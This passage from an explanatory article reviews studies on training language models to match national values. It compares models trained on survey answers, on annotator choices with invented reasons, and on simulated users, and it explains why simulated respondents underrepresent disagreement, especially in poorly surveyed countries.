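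These percentages show which response evaluators thought more typical of their country's values. In one dilemma, a worker has to decide whether to compete with colleagues for a senior job. A Japanese evaluator could mark the reply that avoids competing as more typical and still want encouragement to apply. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which response matched people's own values, but didn't report the answers because the sample was too small to represent a country. Their test therefore shows that the models moved closer to what evaluators thought typical of their country, but not whether people there would rather use them.

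### Training on choices and invented reasons

Dey and colleagues trained their PALMs, five small Llama models released in August 2026, on choices that real people had made in Community Alignment. For each comparison, another language model used the annotator's age, education, politics and other details to write reasons why such a person might prefer the response they chose. These reasons covered personality, national culture, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. Dey and colleagues describe them as plausible explanations, not as the annotators' real reasons. The trained PALMs write similar reasons before answering.

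The table gives each model's average score, from 0 to 1, on four tests: a personality questionnaire, questions on cultural norms, Pew's survey questions and the World Values Survey's moral questions.

| | US | India | Brazil | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM, trained on survey answers | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
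| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama, trained on choices only | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| PALMs, trained on choices and invented reasons | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

PALMs beat the best untrained model by 8.6% on average, with gains ranging from about 2% in France to 14% in India. Much of the gain came from the invented reasons, since training on the choices alone did no better than Gemini in most countries. The reasons may help partly because they use the vocabulary of the theories behind some of the test questions. CultureLLM scored below an untrained Llama in every country, so training on survey answers can make a model worse if the answers are poorly converted into training data.

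Dey and colleagues also report that PALMs predicted Brazilians' choices in PRISM 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Gemini. Agarwal and colleagues count one Brazilian respondent in PRISM.

### Simulated users against real ones

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct comparison of real and simulated judgements. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The first was an ordinary small Llama model, the second was the same model trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, the third was also trained on the participant's own ratings, and the fourth had only a written description of the participant.

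After one response from each, people chose the personally trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the one given a description of the user 17.7%. The model given a description did worse than the ordinary one largely because its answers were shorter. Training on real ratings helped, and most of the gain came from pooling them across people.

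The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate each participant, giving it the person's demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

| | Real people | GPT-4o, reading their conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
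|---|---|---|---|
| Named the participant's favourite model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

Guessing would give 25% in every cell. The 69% is how often people's own ratings agreed with their own rankings, so it is a realistic ceiling. Across all participants, the simulations ranked the four models in the same order as people did, except that they swapped the two closest. A developer could reasonably use the simulations to drop a bad model before a human trial. However, they predicted individual people's preferences poorly, and a model's position on the page affected them far more than it affected people.

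Simulated users also preferred general debates such as remote work or a universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion, British immigration or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. The simulated conversations resembled one another much more than the real ones did, especially on emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt, so better simulators probably exist. But an outside developer doesn't know what people choose to discuss when asked for something contentious in their own country.

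### Where simulation works worst

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested 16 models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. Each model read a short description of a respondent, including their religion and general outlook, and predicted their answers to six questions. The most accurate was a 70-billion-parameter model trained on other answers from the same survey, which was right 57.9% of the time. Predicting the most common answer in each respondent's country would have been right 63.2% of the time.

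The standard deviation of the model's predictions was half that of real answers. It was 70% to 87% of the real figure in the rich Western countries, but 11% in Nigeria. If Nigerians' real answers have a standard deviation of one point, 11% is equivalent to about 99 in 100 simulated Nigerians giving the same answer and one choosing the next point on the scale. A developer who relied on this model would have concluded that Nigerians hardly disagree with one another. Raising the temperature changed fewer than 4% of the answers. The 11% may not hold for other questions or models, because the test used only six questions and a smaller family of models showed little difference between Western and other countries.

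Studies that Wang reviews also found simulated answers closest to those of Western and English-speaking publics. *SimBench* (2025) is a collection of tests on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is random guessing. PALMs scored 65 on a set of American opinion questions but −28 on Latin American survey questions, where Gemini did slightly worse. SimBench also includes Afrobarometer answers from 39 countries, but Dey and colleagues report no score for them.

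Scarce training text is a likely cause. *Lost in Translation* (2023) explains that when a language has little text on the web, more of that text tends to be machine-translated or badly scanned, and that the Bible makes up too much of the non-English text models learn from. A model's predictions of what these speakers think may therefore draw heavily on the Bible and on text written by foreigners. Language can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nigeria's official language is English.

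Simulated people's answers are also too predictable from their descriptions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested 14,000 simulated respondents based on real ones in 28 European countries. The personal details in the descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the simulated answers, they accounted for variation equal to 47% of the human total with GPT-5 mini and 62% with Gemini. A developer relying on simulated answers would see sharper differences between old and young, or religious and secular, than really exist, and would miss much of the disagreement within each group.

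### A model's guess about people it knows little about

In Wang's own experiment, one model's simulated national averages depended mainly on whether it was given the country's name. The experiment used two small models and 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the model was given only a respondent's sex, age and birth year, its national averages had no relation to the real ones, with a typical correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and adding income, schooling, politics and other details brought no consistent gain. Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries predicted a country's results more accurately than the simulation did.

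A correlation of 0.52 may mean that the model has absorbed what surveys measured in a country, or that it repeats what people say about that country. Wang points out that the results look the same either way. Suppose 55% of adults in an unsurveyed country want the family to hear a grave diagnosis first, but a model has learned from travel writing and foreign news that people there put family above everything. If 90% of its simulated respondents want the family told first, simulating 10,000 of them instead of 1,000 will not correct the error. An assistant trained on those answers would give users there a stereotype that seems to come from their own compatriots.

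If a model accurately simulates people in a surveyed country such as Germany, that is weak evidence that it can simulate people nobody has interviewed, because the country's published survey results are probably in the model's training text. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between "survey-shaped output and valid evidence".

### What real answers can anchor

Defenders of generated data reply that PLURAL starts from real answers, and that this measurably improves the results. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their process for India with invented personas in place of IVS respondents. With 5,000 comparisons each, data generated from the personas cut the error by 7.0%, while data generated from real answers cut it by 18.1%. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also finds that descriptions based on people's measured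 values improve predictions, particularly for countries whose values models represent poorly.

Real answers can also correct a simulation. Ziaei cites research that found biases of 24% to 86% in purely simulated estimates and reduced them with real responses. In a simple version, a developer simulates everyone, interviews some of them and adds the average difference:

estimate = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

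Suppose a simulation estimates that 90% of people would say yes. If 55% of 200 interviewed people say yes, but 90% of their simulated versions do, the corrected estimate is 90 − 35 = 55%. The correction removes the bias, but nearly all the information comes from the interviews. At best, the effective sample size is n ÷ (1 − r²), where n is the number of interviews and r is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. If r is 0.5, 200 interviews give as much information as 267 would without the simulation. If r is 0.1, they give as much as 202, and Wang found that simulations recovered almost nothing about individuals.

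Neither method helps with people nobody interviewed. PLURAL's 20 countries include only one in sub-Saharan Africa. The IVS has no questions about how a chatbot should behave, so the model that writes the comparisons has to use its own assumptions to infer what a general opinion implies for a particular request. The trained model's earlier values can also persist. PLURAL's models hardly moved towards their countries' scores on gender equality, perhaps because of their earlier safety training.

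*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents a survey simulator, warns that generated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. Models could still help with such surveys, for example by testing questions before fieldwork or writing varied responses for people to judge.

PLURAL's conversion of survey answers into comparisons would be easy to test on people. Interviewers could put the IVS questions to 300 Zimbabweans, have a model write comparisons from each person's answers, and, a week later, read ten of them to that person and ask which response they prefer. If people chose the response meant to match their answers about as often as they make the same choice when asked twice, a developer could trust the conversion in Zimbabwe. If they chose it only half the time, which is no better than chance, the extra comparisons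 would be worthless there.
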